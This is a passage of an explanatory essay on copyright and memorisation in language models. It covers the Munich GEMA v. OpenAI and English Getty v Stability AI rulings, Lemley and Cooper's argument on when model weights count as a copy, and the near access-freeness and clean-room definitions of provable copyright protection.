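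In the Munich case, GEMA, a collecting society for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over nine German song lyrics. GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in answer to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court found that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for ChatGPT's output to match them by coincidence.

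German law lets people copy works for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception covered neither the memorisation nor the outputs, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. The case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. In July 2026 the lower court also ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, an AI music company, in a case about six songs. That ruling, which is not final, covers training as well as copying, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de.

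The English case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, dropped its claims about training and outputs during the trial. It continued to argue that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge rejected this argument because the model's weights did not store Getty's photographs.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA could point to lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, whereas Getty had dropped its claim about outputs. Lemley and Cooper also note that the English court judged a different kind of model on different evidence. Researchers have extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion, so a case about those images might have been harder for Stability AI to win. Getty has taken its case to the Court of Appeal, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Why Getty's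 appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The EU's highest court may soon clarify the law on model outputs. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's responses infringe copyright. For such claims, the best measurement is how often ordinary prompts produce protected text. A prefix test with thousands of tries could greatly exaggerate that rate.

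### When a probability is a copy

American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will say yes only if the work is straightforward to extract. Under US law, a copy is a material object in which the work is fixed, in a form stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it for more than a moment. A model's weights are stable, but the same weights and prompt may produce the work on one try and something else on the next.

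Lemley and Cooper compare a language model with a word processor. Microsoft Word can produce every *Harry Potter* novel, but only if somebody types the novel in, so nobody would say Word contains it. Whether a model contains a book depends on how much of the text the user has to supply. Llama 3.1 70B needed only a few words to produce the first *Harry Potter* novel, so they think a court would probably find a copy in the model. They think it would find no copy of *Sandman Slim*. By the same reasoning, a prefix test that needs half of a book to extract the other half is better evidence of memorisation than of a copy in the legal sense.

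The hardest cases are works that a model produces once in, say, a thousand tries. Lemley and Cooper think the model probably contains no copy of such a work, because it would be strange to say that it had stored the one matching output but not the other 999. If it had stored every output it could produce, it would contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. In their view, the model holds the ingredients for a copy, and the copy exists only once the model generates it.

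They also give the best reply to this argument. The matching text may have a probability of one in 1,000, while each of the other outputs has a probability of one in 100 million. The protected text is then 100,000 times as likely as any alternative, and beam search may even find it on the first try. A court that counted random samples might therefore miss a copy that a court allowing beam search would find in the same weights. The number of tries is a poor test of what a model contains unless the court also specifies the method. Cooper and colleagues' definition of extractable memorisation fixes both a procedure and a budget in advance.

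If a model contains a copy of a work, then making the model infringes copyright on its face, even if nobody ever prompts it for the work. Each download of an open-weight model would make another copy, and a court could order the model's destruction. A developer could reply that the copying was too trivial to matter, and Lemley and Cooper suggest that this defence might cover text that is very hard to extract.

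The developer could also claim fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying. Two US courts have accepted this defence for training language models. But in September 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling for Thomson Reuters against a former rival in legal research, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Lemley and Cooper call the outcome they predict for memorised works unsatisfying as policy and propose changing the law. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the lawsuits, though he had no clients when the article came out.)

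The same probability can therefore matter in one area of law and not in another. If a model produces a page of a novel once in a thousand tries, a US court might find that the model contains no copy. A European regulator is unlikely to consider the risk insignificant if a model produces a patient's phone number at that rate, since an attacker can generate a thousand candidates in minutes and check them by calling.

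### Near access-freeness

Some computer scientists want to prove that a model will not infringe copyright, and they have borrowed the idea of indistinguishability to do so. Under US law, someone who writes the same poem as another poet without ever having had access to the original has not copied it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore compare a model with a "safe" model that had no access to the protected work. In the strictest version of their definition, a model is $k$-near access-free for a prompt $x$ if, for every protected work $C$ and every output $y$,

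$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^k \times \text{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

This resembles differential privacy, but it limits only what the model outputs, not everything that someone could learn from its weights. It also limits only how much more often the model produces a protected text than the safe model does, because producing it less often does no harm.

Suppose a poem has a distinctive last line. When asked for a poem about the sea, an ordinary model produces that line 20% of the time, and a model that never trained on the poem produces it once in a trillion attempts. The ratio is 200 billion, so $k$ must be at least 37.5 bits, which is too large to give any protection.

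Vyas and colleagues show how to do better by training two models on separate halves of the data. For each possible output, the developer takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up to sum to 1. If the poem is in only one half, the smaller probability for its last line is one in a trillion. If the smaller probabilities sum to 0.5, scaling doubles them, so the combined model gives the line once in 500 billion tries, and $k$ is 1. If the poem is famous enough to appear in both halves, both models may have memorised it, and combining them does not help.

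*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) objects to the whole approach because methods like this one limit how much a work can influence a model, while copyright law permits many kinds of influence. Suppose the poem is about a lighthouse keeper who falls in love with the fog. A model that trained on it might use that premise in 10% of its sea poems, and the safe model in only 0.01%. That difference alone requires a $k$ of about 10, so a developer who chose a $k$ of 1 would have to suppress the premise, even though a premise is an idea, which anyone may use. The law also allows some quotation, for instance in criticism.

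Some of the same researchers have since argued that copyright law should not rely on memorisation either. As Lemley and Cooper describe it, *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) compares extraction to reconstructing an image from a brain scan, where the reconstruction software supplies much of the picture. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, because the model under test generates the text itself. Their reply is convincing when a short prompt yields a long passage, but less so when the prompt contains most of the answer.

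### The clean room

Near access-freeness can also be too weak. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), Aloni Cohen proves that models can satisfy it and still enable verbatim copying. This could happen because the limit applies to each prompt separately. Suppose that $k$ is 5 and that the safe model gives each next word of the poem a probability of 1/32. The other model may be up to $2^5 = 32$ times as likely to produce that word, so it may produce the correct word every time. A user who asks for one word at a time can then get 20 words in a row, which the safe model would produce about once in $10^{30}$ attempts.

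Cohen's alternative is named after the software industry's clean-room practice, in which engineers who have never seen a rival's program write one that does the same job. The definition compares what a user would produce with the real model and in a clean room, where the model is trained without the protected work or anything derived from it. A user counts as blameless if their probability of producing a copy in the clean room is at most $\beta$. The training procedure is safe if every blameless user has at most a small probability, $\kappa$, of producing a copy with the real model.

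Three users show how this applies to the poem, if $\beta$ is one in a trillion:

| What the user does | Chance of a copy in the clean room | Chance with the real model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a poem about the sea | One in a trillion | 20% | The procedure fails |
| Asks for the poem one word at a time | About one in $10^{30}$ | 100% | The procedure fails |
| Pastes in the poem and asks for a copy | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | The user is not blameless |

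The definition catches the word-by-word attack because it covers everything the user does, not just one prompt. It also meets part of Elkin-Koren and colleagues' objection, because only outputs similar enough to infringe count as copies. A model may therefore use the lighthouse keeper and the fog any number of times.

Cohen proves that differentially private training provides this protection if no two items in the training data derive from the same protected work. For a single work, a blameless user's chance of producing a copy is then at most $e^{\varepsilon}\beta + \delta$. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 0$, this bound is about seven in a trillion for the user who wants a sea poem. A poem that appears on a thousand websites breaks the condition, and so does a bestseller that reviewers and fans quote widely online. The proof is therefore least useful for famous works, which are often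 the easiest to extract.

Both definitions suit a developer planning a training run better than an author suing over a finished model. The author has no clean-room model to compare with the finished one, and would have to rely on extraction and a matched comparison.
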